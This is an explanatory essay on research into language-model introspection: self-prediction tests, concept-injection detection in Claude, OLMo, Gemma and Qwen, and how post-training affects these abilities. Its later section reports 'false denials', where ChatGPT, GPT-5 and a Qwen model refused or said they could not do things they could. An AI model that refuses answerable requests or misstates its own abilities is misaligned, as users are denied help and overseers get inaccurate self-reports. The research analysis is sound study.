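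The models' ability to predict their own outputs was also limited. Before the special training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 32.6% to 49.4%, and models still failed to predict properties of longer outputs such as stories. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that an ordinary chatbot introspects when it says "I don't know".

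Kadavath and colleagues came closer to the question of refusals by comparing two models. Each model had a small advantage in predicting its own success, but only after it was trained to make such predictions. A direct test would train an outside model to predict which of another model's answers would be wrong, and check whether seeing the refusals as well as the questions and answers improved its predictions.

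### Detecting changes in internal activity

In another kind of experiment, researchers add a pattern associated with a concept to the model's internal activity while it processes unrelated text, then ask it whether it notices anything. The prompt doesn't reveal the answer, so a correct report must depend on the model's own activity.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, showed the strongest introspective abilities. Post-training also made a large difference. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. The paper concludes that post-training can affect how well an underlying ability is brought out, much like the unlocking claim Fu and colleagues made about ChatGPT.

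*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared the base, supervised, DPO and final versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. Each version's score was how often it detected an added concept minus how often it reported one that wasn't there, so guessing scores 0. DPO enabled detection above chance, and the researchers repeated this with 5,000 preference examples. The same method raised the base version of Gemma 3 27B to only 4.6 percentage points above chance, compared with 38.2 for Google's tuned version, so other parts of Google's post-training probably matter too.

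So few examples are unlikely to have built the whole detection mechanism, which suggests that they unlocked an ability the model already had. They could still have taught the model when to report what it detects. Noticing an unusual pattern is also a different task from noticing a missing fact, so a model that does the first well might still be a poor judge of whether it can answer a question.

### When a model denies an ability it has

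A false denial occurs when a model says it can't do something that it can do. ChatGPT did this in 2022 with questions it could answer once the user reworded them, and GPT-5 did it with economic figures. Researchers can estimate the rate of false denials by requiring an attempt after each refusal:

D = P( correct when made to answer | declined )

On multiple-choice questions, D has to be compared with the rate expected from guessing. Meng and colleagues didn't make this comparison for Qwen3 8B, so it is unclear how many of the model's refusals on ordinary questions were false denials.

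In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the internal activity of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, although its internal activity contained clear signs that it had detected the change. Those signs faded in the final layers. When the researchers included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which the model reported the change rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

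False reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that the document did more than encourage the model to say yes. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had added. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, but perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would require 3.17 bits.

A model should decline to answer when a mistake would be harmful enough, even if it would often have been right. A defender of the reliability reading could therefore count some apparent false denials as sensible caution. Caution justifies withholding the answer, but it doesn't make "I can't" an accurate description of what the model can do. "I'm not sure enough to answer" would be accurate, and a user could then ask for a best guess.
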